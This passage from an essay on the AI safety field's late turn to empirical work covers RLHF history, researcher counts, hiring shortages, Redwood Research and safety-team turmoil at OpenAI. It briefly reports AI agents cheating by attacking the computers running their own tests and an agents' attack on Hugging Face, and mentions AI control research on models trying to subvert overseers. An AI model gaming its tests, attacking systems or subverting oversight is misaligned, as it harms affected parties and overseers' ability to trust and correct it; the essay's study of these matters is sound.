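Other researchers used both Gridworlds and Safety Gym. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tested its method in Island Navigation, one of the Gridworlds, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both among the popular tests in its field. In 2023 a group at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software because OpenAI was no longer maintaining the original. Researchers who work on robots and control therefore still use its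 design, but few people working on language models have reason to run it.

Figures on current use are hard to find, but it's fairly clear why the two environments matter less to AI safety than they once did. Their agents learned from scratch by moving around a small world, while a language model has already been trained on much of the internet and acts by writing text and code. Toy environments were also useful for studying cheating when no real system was capable enough to cheat in an interesting way. Once agents had attacked the computers running their own tests, researchers no longer needed a gridworld to show that such cheating could happen. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar point in 2022. They described earlier alignment research as rather abstract, citing small artificial settings as one example, and presented their own work as a test on systems that customers were using.

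Leike was the first author of the Gridworlds paper and became one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team. Alex Ray, who helped create Safety Gym, is an author of the InstructGPT paper. Some of the people who built these environments therefore went on to work on language models, though the environments themselves did not carry over. It's hard to know how much the experience of building them contributed, since Leike was also working on RLHF while he worked on Gridworlds.

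The idea of a separate cost reached language models later in 2023, when some of the Peking researchers used it in a version of RLHF with two learned models, one for how helpful an answer is and one for how harmful. InstructGPT had used a single reward and favoured helpfulness during training. Know-how did move from toy robots to chatbots in this case, but it took about four years and other people did it.

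### How fast things went stale

Code became outdated fastest. OpenAI's language team needed new infrastructure within about a year of the 2017 paper, and the code that Ziegler and colleagues released worked only with a small version of GPT-2. Data stayed useful somewhat longer. Several years after Stiennon and colleagues published their comparisons, researchers elsewhere were still using them to test rival methods.

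Know-how carried over when the next system was similar. What the team learned about labellers in 2019 was useful in 2020 and 2022 because people were judging text each time. The move from games to text was harder, and the belief in constant feedback shows that experience with one kind of system can mislead people about the next. This is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts. It counts against the view that safety researchers should have started in 2014, because the networks of that year were even less like language models than those of 2017.

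The author lists of the RLHF papers give a very rough estimate of how fast people leave. Two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper were also on the 2022 paper, nearly five years later. That implies a *d* of about 0.23 a year in the earlier formula for the growth of a trained group, compared with the 0.15 assumed there. At that rate, each researcher would have to train someone new about every four years to keep the group from shrinking. But six people are a tiny sample, and people can stop appearing on these papers without leaving the field. Amodei, Brown and Shane Legg, three of the four missing in 2022, all went on working in AI.

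The number of authors more than tripled over the same period, but early researchers training others can't explain all of that growth. OpenAI was hiring quickly, and some of the new authors, such as John Schulman, were already experts. Schulman had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm that the team had been using since 2019.

RLHF and Olah's line of research also succeeded at organizations with other advantages. OpenAI's safety researchers could work with GPT-2 before most outsiders had access to it, and Radford worked on both that model and RLHF. A nonprofit running experiments on small networks would have had neither advantage when language models arrived. The RLHF papers are therefore stronger evidence that larger safety teams inside the labs would have helped than that MIRI should have changed direction earlier.

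All three lines of work are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember RLHF because it ended up in products that hundreds of millions of people use, and Olah's work because a leading lab built a team around it. Even Gridworlds and Safety Gym were widely known in their day. Early projects that left no method, tools or researchers behind are much harder to find. A fairer test would start with a list made at the time, such as the 37 teams that won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015, and count how many of their members later applied what they had learned to language models. The share would almost certainly be lower than these three cases suggest.

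## Did the late turn leave too few experienced people to hire?

An earlier start would have helped most if it had produced the kinds of people safety teams now struggle to find. Engineers can retrain in about a year but research leads can't, so the late turn is more likely to have caused a shortage of leads than a shortage of engineers.

### Counting the field

There is no register of AI safety researchers, so every count depends on a list that someone has compiled. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and arrived at about 300 technical researchers. After readers disputed some of the entries, McAleese lowered the estimate for one group, Epoch, from ten people to four.

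McAleese counted again in 2025 and found about 600 technical researchers at nearly 70 organisations, plus about 500 people working on policy and other non-technical subjects. The staff numbers are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. A researcher at Russell's center in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical people where McAleese had 10, and another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 where McAleese had 30. The count includes one organisation twice, but it also misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, so 600 is probably too low.

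McAleese's model, which relies on organisations' present sizes, implies about 50 researchers in 2015. Someone who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

A different method gives much higher numbers for the labs. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) describes a count by the London firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their combined staff. Glass.ai counted 119 at Anthropic, whereas McAleese counted 40. Glass.ai defined safety much more broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health, and also counted temporary fellows and outsiders paid to find bugs. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but would not provide their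 own.

| Year | People | Who they were | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | Researchers on extreme risks from AI | One person's memory |
| 2020 | 94, of whom at least 37 full-time | People who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 | Misses researchers who didn't post there |
| 2022 | About 300 | Technical staff of safety organisations | Staff numbers partly guessed |
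| 2025 | About 600 | The same, from a longer list | Misses many academics and some lab staff |
| 2026 | 373 | Safety staff at four labs only | Very broad definition of safety |

The table's rows measure different things, so we can't calculate a precise growth rate from them. They do show that the field was tiny when the late turn began and that most of its members joined after that. In the 2025 count, about 40% of the researchers worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Fewer than a fifth worked at organisations that existed before 2019.

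### Plenty of beginners

The best data on newcomers come from MATS, a fellowship founded in 2021 that pairs people entering the field with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%).

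About three-quarters of MATS applicants in 2026 expressed interest in empirical research, more than twice as many as in theory, though they could choose several tracks. Whatever held back experimental work in 2014, it no longer lacks volunteers. MATS is only one of many such programmes, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships in AI safety during 2026. That is three or four times the number of technical researchers McAleese had counted the year before.

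Jobs for these people are scarcer. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) looked at 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising in June 2026. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small and leaves out the big labs and any job that was never advertised, but the figures fit what employers say in interviews.

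It's less clear that mentors are scarce. In *Summer 2026*, MATS promised 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a generous ratio compared with most graduate schools. It accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for the winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. Some of those it rejected may be inexperienced or work on topics MATS considers less important, but apparently many more people want to supervise newcomers than MATS is willing to use.

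Mentors' choices suggest that the number of places was not the only limit on the number of fellows either. In 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 189 of these as people they might take, and 63 of the 189 ended up on a waiting list. If mentors ranked everyone they thought good enough, MATS could have grown by only half before running out of acceptable candidates. But mentors with room for only one fellow had little reason to rank many applicants, so there may have been more acceptable candidates than they ranked.

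### What employers want

MATS has twice interviewed the people who do the hiring. In the first half of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues spoke to 31 senior researchers, managers, funders and others, and sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors come up with new research directions and work out how to test them. Amplifiers manage people and projects, and know enough of the science to do it well.

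Safety teams at the big labs most wanted experienced iterators with a strong background in machine learning. These teams had long lists of experiments to run, and questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organisations also wanted iterators but would accept less experience. Organisations growing from ten to thirty people increasingly wanted amplifiers. Hardly anyone wanted to hire connectors, since most small organisations already had one as their founder, and one interviewee complained about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

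These answers partly support the case for an earlier start, because someone who had run safety experiments since 2014 would have become something very close to an experienced iterator. But yams and colleagues thought organisations could also recruit iterators from outside AI safety, although these recruits might need six months or more of further training. They thought hiring connectors from outside was nearly impossible, because the best preparation for reasoning about AI safety is to do a lot of it.

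Some of the best-known connectors came out of the theoretical period. The interviewers' examples include Christiano, who had written agent foundations papers, and Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who had both worked at MIRI. Their examples of iterators include Chris Olah, who trained at Google, and Dan Hendrycks and Ethan Perez, who did machine learning PhDs. These are only a few well-known people, but they suggest that the alignment field was already producing connectors while iterators came from machine learning.

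By the end of 2025 the shortage had shifted to senior staff. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise incoming juniors. A senior researcher can guide only so many people before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore tried to hire people who needed almost no guidance, and relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would take up time they couldn't spare. Some larger organisations were held back by their own bureaucracies, which wouldn't approve new posts.

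The interviewees also expected AI to widen the gap. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and have to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experimental work. If they are right, the skills an early start would have taught most directly are losing value, except for judgement about which experiments are worth running.

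Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave similar reasons in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026). Employers told him they had money and work to do, but that applicants weren't good enough. They lacked people who could soon lead projects or manage others. Some managers at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 people, and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team was managing 18.

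METR's pay is useful evidence of a shortage, because employers in most industries complain that they can't find good people, and an interview study can't show how much they would pay to solve the problem. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says it could raise the money to grow many times over but can't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. The salary doesn't prove that suitable people are rare in general, because METR has to compete with the labs. Anthropic was advertising alignment jobs at $350,000 to $500,000, according to 세계일보's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, which also reports LinkedIn's estimate that demand for AI safety staff had grown by 91% in a year.

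Experienced people from other fields are also trying to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 established professionals who were making serious efforts to do so. Most had volunteered after reading an earlier article, so the interviews don't show how many others there are. But employers who want senior people and still overlook such applicants must be looking for something narrower than seniority, probably a record in AI safety or a recommendation from someone they know.

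### Can training programmes make leads?

Kidd has written that training a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that it often requires an apprenticeship with scarce mentors, who pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. This is the human capital argument applied to the present. If it is right, ten weeks at MATS can't replace years of experience, and MATS doesn't claim that they can. Yams and colleagues say that the program relies heavily on choosing applicants who are already most of the way to being researchers.

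MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Many of them might have done so anyway. An alumni survey from late 2025 looks even better but is hard to use. MATS received 123 replies, mostly from people who were doing well. In its table, between 83% and 100% of each group report working at a safety organisation, while the summary gives "50–80%+". The table also lists all 18 people in the latest group as working at a frontier lab and 94% of them as working at safety organisations. Those figures are compatible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

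Survey respondents could name more than one thing they thought they had gained. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but most of the answers concerned ways of becoming known and trusted. An earlier generation of experimenters could have taught newcomers skills and also helped them become known and trusted, for example by writing references.

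Some people in the field think that programmes like MATS are training the wrong kind of person. In a discussion of how the programme selects people, one critic argued that big, growing organisations create pressure to produce skilled workers for existing projects, when the field is at least as short of people who can run things. Kidd's figures give this some support. He says MATS fellows who arrive with research experience do much better than those without it, and he advises many people to stay at university and finish a PhD. A mentor in the same discussion recalled a three-month internship in 2017 spent thinking about AI safety. It produced little to show an employer but seems to have led to deeper work later. This counts in favour of the theorists, or at least against the idea that only experiments build judgement.

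### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is an example of people from the theoretical side of the field taking up experiments late. Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito founded it in 2021 to do applied alignment research on neural networks. Shlegeris had long been interested in AI risk, and in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* he recalls reading LessWrong as a child in about 2010. He worked as a software engineer at PayPal and the recruiting company Triplebyte, and joined MIRI in 2017, when it was starting its private research programme. His critics say he spent a good part of his time there on recruitment.

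By 2021, Shlegeris had four years in the field but little experience of training neural networks. Redwood began learning the skill and teaching it to others. In 2022 it twice ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, a three-week course in Berkeley in which participants built language models and other networks from scratch. The course addressed the shortage of engineers, and the organisers of a later course, ARENA, adapted its materials.

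In 2023 a group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood, complaining in part that it lacked senior machine learning staff. When readers pointed to Shlegeris's years as an engineer, the critics replied that they meant expertise in machine learning specifically. They added that, to their knowledge, Redwood had let its more experienced machine learning researchers go. If so, Redwood had found such people but not kept them, and the field's history can't fully explain the gap. The critics did not say why those researchers left.

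Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at Berkeley, disagreed about Shlegeris, whom he considered "a stronger researcher than most people with ML PhDs". He thought Shlegeris was weaker than they were at experiments but very strong conceptually, in ways that carry over to machine learning. His defence partly supports the critics' point, because an earlier turn to experiments would have taught the skill he found lacking.

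The lack of experience doesn't seem to have held Redwood back for long. Its leaders started on neural networks in 2021, and at the end of 2023 its researchers published their first paper on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Within three years of that start, Redwood's agenda was widely adopted. Control has since become one of the field's main research directions, and Kidd cites Shlegeris's work on it as an example of what a connector does. If MIRI had worked on neural networks in 2017, Shlegeris might have had a better start and Redwood's first two years might have gone more smoothly. But control depended more on thinking clearly about what a hostile model might do than on years of experience training models.

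Redwood is a single case, and it's well known partly because it recovered. Other groups that turned to experiments late may have closed or changed direction without anyone writing about them.

### Does early training last?

The case for early experiments assumes that a spell of research early in a career changes what people do for decades. Good evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* (2021), Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness studied 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975 to train as researchers at the US National Institutes of Health. Young doctors could be drafted for the Vietnam War, and two or three years at the Institutes counted as service, so many applied who might otherwise have had no interest in research.

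Azoulay and colleagues compared doctors who trained at the Institutes with applicants who passed a first screening but were turned down, adjusting for differences in their records. Those who trained there were twice as likely to go into research jobs and considerably less likely to switch later to purely clinical work. Over their careers they published more and received more citations and grants. They also kept doing the kind of research they had learned there, which moved between laboratory and patient, and taught it to others as they rose to senior positions in American medicine.

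This is close to what defenders of early experiments have in mind, including the part about training others. But the study isn't a randomised experiment. Interviewers at the Institutes may have picked the more gifted or committed applicants for reasons that don't appear in their records, which would make the training look more effective than it was. Also, a doctor who was turned down usually went off to treat patients, whereas many of the people who might have run safety experiments in 2016 would have been doing machine learning research anyway. And the trainees worked in one of the world's best research centres, beside scientists who already knew how to do the work. A safety team at DeepMind could have offered something like that in 2016, unlike a small nonprofit teaching itself to train networks in 2014.

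In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected German and Austrian science departments. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. The extent of each loss varied between departments. Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists cut its output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings cut it by about 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later. Losing leading scientists did particular damage, apparently because they attracted other good ones.

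If people matter so much more than equipment, the alignment field probably lost more by not training researchers than by not building tools. But Waldinger measured the loss of established scientists, many of them among the best in the world, and in 2014 the alignment field had no such people in neural network research. His figures are also for departments, so they count the harm done when scientists moved elsewhere, even though other universities may have gained from those moves. Similarly, if the alignment field had persuaded a machine learning researcher to move into safety in 2016, it would have gained a researcher whom another group lost.

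Both studies suggest that differences lasting only a few years, at the start of a career or in a department's make-up, can have long-lasting effects. Neither is enough to estimate how many more leads an earlier turn to empirical work would have produced by the time safety teams tried to hire them.

### How much of the shortage comes from the late turn?

MATS Research attributes the shortage of supervisors to fast growth, which causes one in any field. If a field grows at a rate *r* each year and nobody leaves, the share of its members with at least six years' experience is

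1 / (1 + *r*)^6

If the field grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to the 2025 data, veterans make up 32% of it. If it doubles every year, they make up less than 2%. The formula doesn't depend on when the field began, so a field that started earlier and grew at the same rate would be larger but would have just as few veterans for each newcomer.

Some teams are growing much faster than 21%. Kidd estimated on The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and that MATS and the nonprofit FAR.AI were doubling. When a team triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year. No plausible change to the field in 2014 would have produced enough experienced people within it for such a team to hire.

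A rough calculation shows how the two causes compare. All its assumptions are illustrative:

1. A research lead needs six years of experience and can direct four other people. A field of 600 in 2025 then needs 120 leads.
2. About 100 people were working on AI safety in 2019, and 15% leave each year. About 40 of them are left in 2025.
3. Half of these 40 spent their early years on theory and can't lead experiments. This leaves 20 leads, 100 fewer than the field needs.

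If the field had stayed at its 2022 size of 300, it would have needed only 60 leads and been short 40, so growth after 2022 accounts for 60 of the missing 100. If everyone in the field had been running experiments by 2019, there would have been 20 more leads, so the late turn accounts for 20 of the 100.

The result depends heavily on how many people a lead can direct. If the number is nine, which is still fewer than some managers at the labs have, the field needs 60 leads and is missing 40. Without the growth after 2022 it would be missing 10. Without the late turn it would be missing 20. (The two effects overlap, so they add up to more than the whole shortage.)

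| | Four people per lead | Nine people per lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leads missing in 2025 | 100 | 40 |
| Missing if the field had not grown after 2022 | 40 | 10 |
| Missing if everyone had run experiments by 2019 | 80 | 20 |

Growth after 2022 is therefore the bigger cause in both cases, and the late turn accounts for between a fifth and a half of the shortage. The upper figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumptions that years of theory are useless preparation for leading experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's and Shlegeris's careers, and that every theorist would have made a good experimenter. It also leaves out experienced researchers who joined from ordinary machine learning. But the calculation doesn't count anyone the early experimenters would have trained before 2019 either. If each had trained even one person, the effect of the late turn could be twice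 as large.

The surveys of employers all date from 2024 or later, so there is little direct evidence about the years when the field was turning to experiments. Cotra's 2021 complaint that few organisations could take on newcomers suggests that leads were already scarce, as does Redwood's early history. But under the same assumptions, the late turn explains less of the shortage at that time. Of the 30 or so people working on AI risk in about 2016, 12 would still have been in the field in 2022, when it had 300 people and needed 60 leads. If half of those 12 were theorists, turning them into experimenters would have supplied six more leads. To have had all 60, the field would have needed about 150 people running experiments in 2016, five times as many as it had doing research of any kind.

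## How early entrants shaped safety teams inside AI labs

The field could not have trained enough people before 2019 to lead today's safety teams. But a few people may change how a company behaves if they join while it is small. Some early empirical safety researchers had that chance at OpenAI and DeepMind, and later at Anthropic.

Early entrants might have influenced a lab in two ways. Someone who can build and debug models takes part in decisions that an outside critic learns about afterwards, such as which experiment to run next or how much computing power it gets. Early entrants may also have set habits that later recruits copied, which is much easier for one person to do in a company of fifty than in a company of ten thousand.

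Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, reasoning that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only worked on reducing the risks. Holden Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

### OpenAI's first safety team

Dario Amodei had worked on machine learning at Google and Baidu before joining OpenAI in the middle of 2016. A year later, when OpenAI had about 55 staff, Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. Amodei said that colleagues broadly supported safety work, though they disagreed about how much anyone could do so early.

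Two people out of 55 is just under 4%. Glass.ai found 3% at four labs in 2026, using a much broader definition of safety. The early entrants therefore don't seem to have raised safety's share of the workforce, although without them it might have fallen further as the labs grew.

The best-documented example of influence is small. Amodei persuaded Christiano to skip simulated feedback, so OpenAI began learning to collect human judgements years before it had a product that needed them. An outside critic would not have been in that conversation. But Amodei was persuading another safety researcher, not OpenAI's management, and Christiano would presumably have turned to real feedback before long.

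A project called Universe is harder to interpret. It was software that let AI agents play thousands of browser games, and Amodei, who helped with the machine learning, saw it as a way to study safety. Researchers could train an agent on one racing game and watch how it misbehaved in another. But OpenAI also wanted agents that could learn across many environments, so it had reason to build Universe anyway. (The software turned out to be awkward for training, and by the time of the interview OpenAI was giving it less priority.)

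The team's work continued after its first leaders left. When Geoffrey Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the language model team. At the start of 2021 Christiano left to return to theory, and Jan Leike replaced him. Some members had meanwhile begun applying RLHF to OpenAI's products and formed a separate team under Ryan Lowe. This fits the idea that early staff pass their habits on to later staff, but nearly all the people in charge were early entrants themselves.

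TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduces Amodei as team lead for safety research at OpenAI. By 2020 Amodei was vice president of research, according to Fortune (2025). It's hard to imagine someone who had never trained a model getting that job. It gave a safety researcher authority over much more than safety, but it also made Amodei responsible for making OpenAI's models more capable. People who blame safety researchers for speeding up AI object to that kind of work.

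### DeepMind

Less is on record about DeepMind's early team. Amodei told Wiblin that the two companies had similar views on safety and were sharing their safety research. Shane Legg was one of the DeepMind researchers who worked on the 2017 preferences paper.

Legg was one of DeepMind's founders, so the first safety researchers there did not have to persuade everyone above them that the subject mattered. That probably made their work easier, but it also makes it harder to credit them with the company's interest in safety. Anca Dragan, who now leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was one of the academics who joined Stuart Russell in launching the Berkeley center in 2016. Her career is a point in favour of donors starting sooner by backing academics who may later run a lab's safety work.

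### The departure that led to Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy. Both Amodeis later criticised OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2021 they founded Anthropic with others, including Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 preferences paper, and Chris Olah. In its introduction to an interview with the Amodeis, the Future of Life Institute described a plan to do research first and create commercial value later.

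Anthropic is the clearest case of early entrants changing the industry, since the company would hardly exist without them. Starting it also required the skills that the human capital argument is about, because nobody could have started a rival to OpenAI without knowing how to train large models. However, people who worry about a race between labs may well think the world is no better for having another company at the frontier.

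The departure also suggests that the early entrants had less influence at OpenAI than they wanted. By early 2021 Amodei, Irving and Christiano had all left, so any changes they had made depended on the staff who remained.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

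About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to that amount. OpenAI had not explained how to measure the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be only 5% of the total a year later and a little over 1% the year after that.

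Researchers could also ask for extra chips between the company's quarterly budgets, but Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He still urged OpenAI's staff to change the company's culture themselves, in a parting message quoted by Goldman (2024).

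Leike had as much standing from safety experiments as almost anyone. According to OODA Loop, he had worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet Kahn's sources said that only Sutskever had enough political capital to win the team's arguments about computing power. Sutskever had earned it mainly by making AI more capable and helping to found the company. In November 2023 he voted, as a board member, to fire Altman, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case even Sutskever's influence had not been enough.

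OpenAI's leaders still supported experiments. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and close feedback, with more emphasis on models in development than on theories about future ones. The early entrants' preference for experiments had become company policy, but that did not protect a team concerned mainly with systems that did not exist yet.

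According to The Next Web, OpenAI has since closed its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024, and its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that the research leads for each type of risk report to the head of safety (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The argument for spreading safety staff through the research organisation is that it gives them a more direct say in decisions about models and launches. That could be true, so the number of teams closed is a poor measure of how much influence safety staff have lost.

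Departures are better evidence of how early entrants shaped safety teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's safety staff, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* names several of those who left, including Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote three of OpenAI's main RLHF papers. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated and were "individually giving up".

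### How labs change the people in them

Companies also influence their researchers. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had been room for research with no commercial use even as the business grew. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what their staff could publish.

In the same December 2025 article, an anonymous former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The former employee said this affected which projects people took on, since there was little point in spending months on something they might never be allowed to publish. A former researcher said claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers.

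Under such a system, the research can change even if nobody changes their mind about safety. People stop proposing certain projects, and newcomers never start them because they copy what they see. This copying could spread an early entrant's good habits, but it can also spread caution about embarrassing the company.

Kokotajlo made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024), saying that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what OpenAI considered fit to publish. TechBriefly (2026) quotes a farewell message from Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, about a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting OpenAI. All these critics had left, and people who leave unhappy are more likely to talk to reporters. Still, Cunningham worked on economics, so the pressure apparently wasn't confined to safety research.

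### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That summer the company had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The three gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

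| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job |
| Balesni | An agreement between labs to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection | Talking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that Balesni had leaked secrets | Never shared company secrets, and kept managers informed |
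| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given access for recruiting and ignored requests to remove it; Wang opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

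The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person on the app Signal to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected source of a leak to the press, which Greenblatt denies. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such.

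Outsiders can't tell who is right. Understanding AI notes that a company that had fired people for criticising it would have strong reasons not to admit it, so OpenAI's assurances can do little to calm the remaining staff. But a company that had good reasons for the firings might also be unable to explain them without revealing more secrets.

Before they lost their jobs, the three had the kind of access that the case for working inside labs depends on. Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, and discussed a similar proposal with a board member. Korbak argued for giving METR more access, and OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. They did have influence, but only while the company trusted them.

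None of the three did early empirical work in the sense used here. Korbak's PhD dates from around the time of GPT-2, Wang was a policy intern at OpenAI in 2019, and Balesni helped found the safety group Apollo Research in 2023. If early staff shaped the three, it was by setting habits. The letter cites norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outsiders "since its early days", though people defending their conduct have an obvious reason to call it a tradition.

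Outside groups are also getting some of this access. By October, Anthropic had agreed to let METR's staff use its offices and internal systems much as employees do, except for secrets such as model designs. OpenAI said it had tried embedding researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the proposal.

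Amodei, Olah and Leike all signed, and Wang says she coined the term "pacing". The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports the results:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

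Anthropic, which early entrants founded, has by far the highest share of staff who signed. Influence from within would produce this result, but people worried about AI also prefer to work there, and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed. The number of signatures had grown to 1,386 by Wang's later count, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading labs, but it is about 5% of Trask's total for three companies.

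There are other explanations for the support. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only the week before (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Several signatories said they signed because of the speed of recent progress. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, so it did not come purely from inside the labs. The signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than panic (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

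The letter is evidence against a simple version of the view that people adapt to their employers. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down, and that his work might even speed it up a little. In September 2026, as head of a leading lab, he called for a slowdown. Altman did too, although the Hindustan Times reports that both endorsed it after METR's report and a public resignation at Anthropic. A slowdown that applied to every lab would put each company at much less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, so Amodei and Altman could support one without giving up much to competitors.

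### What a larger early group could have changed

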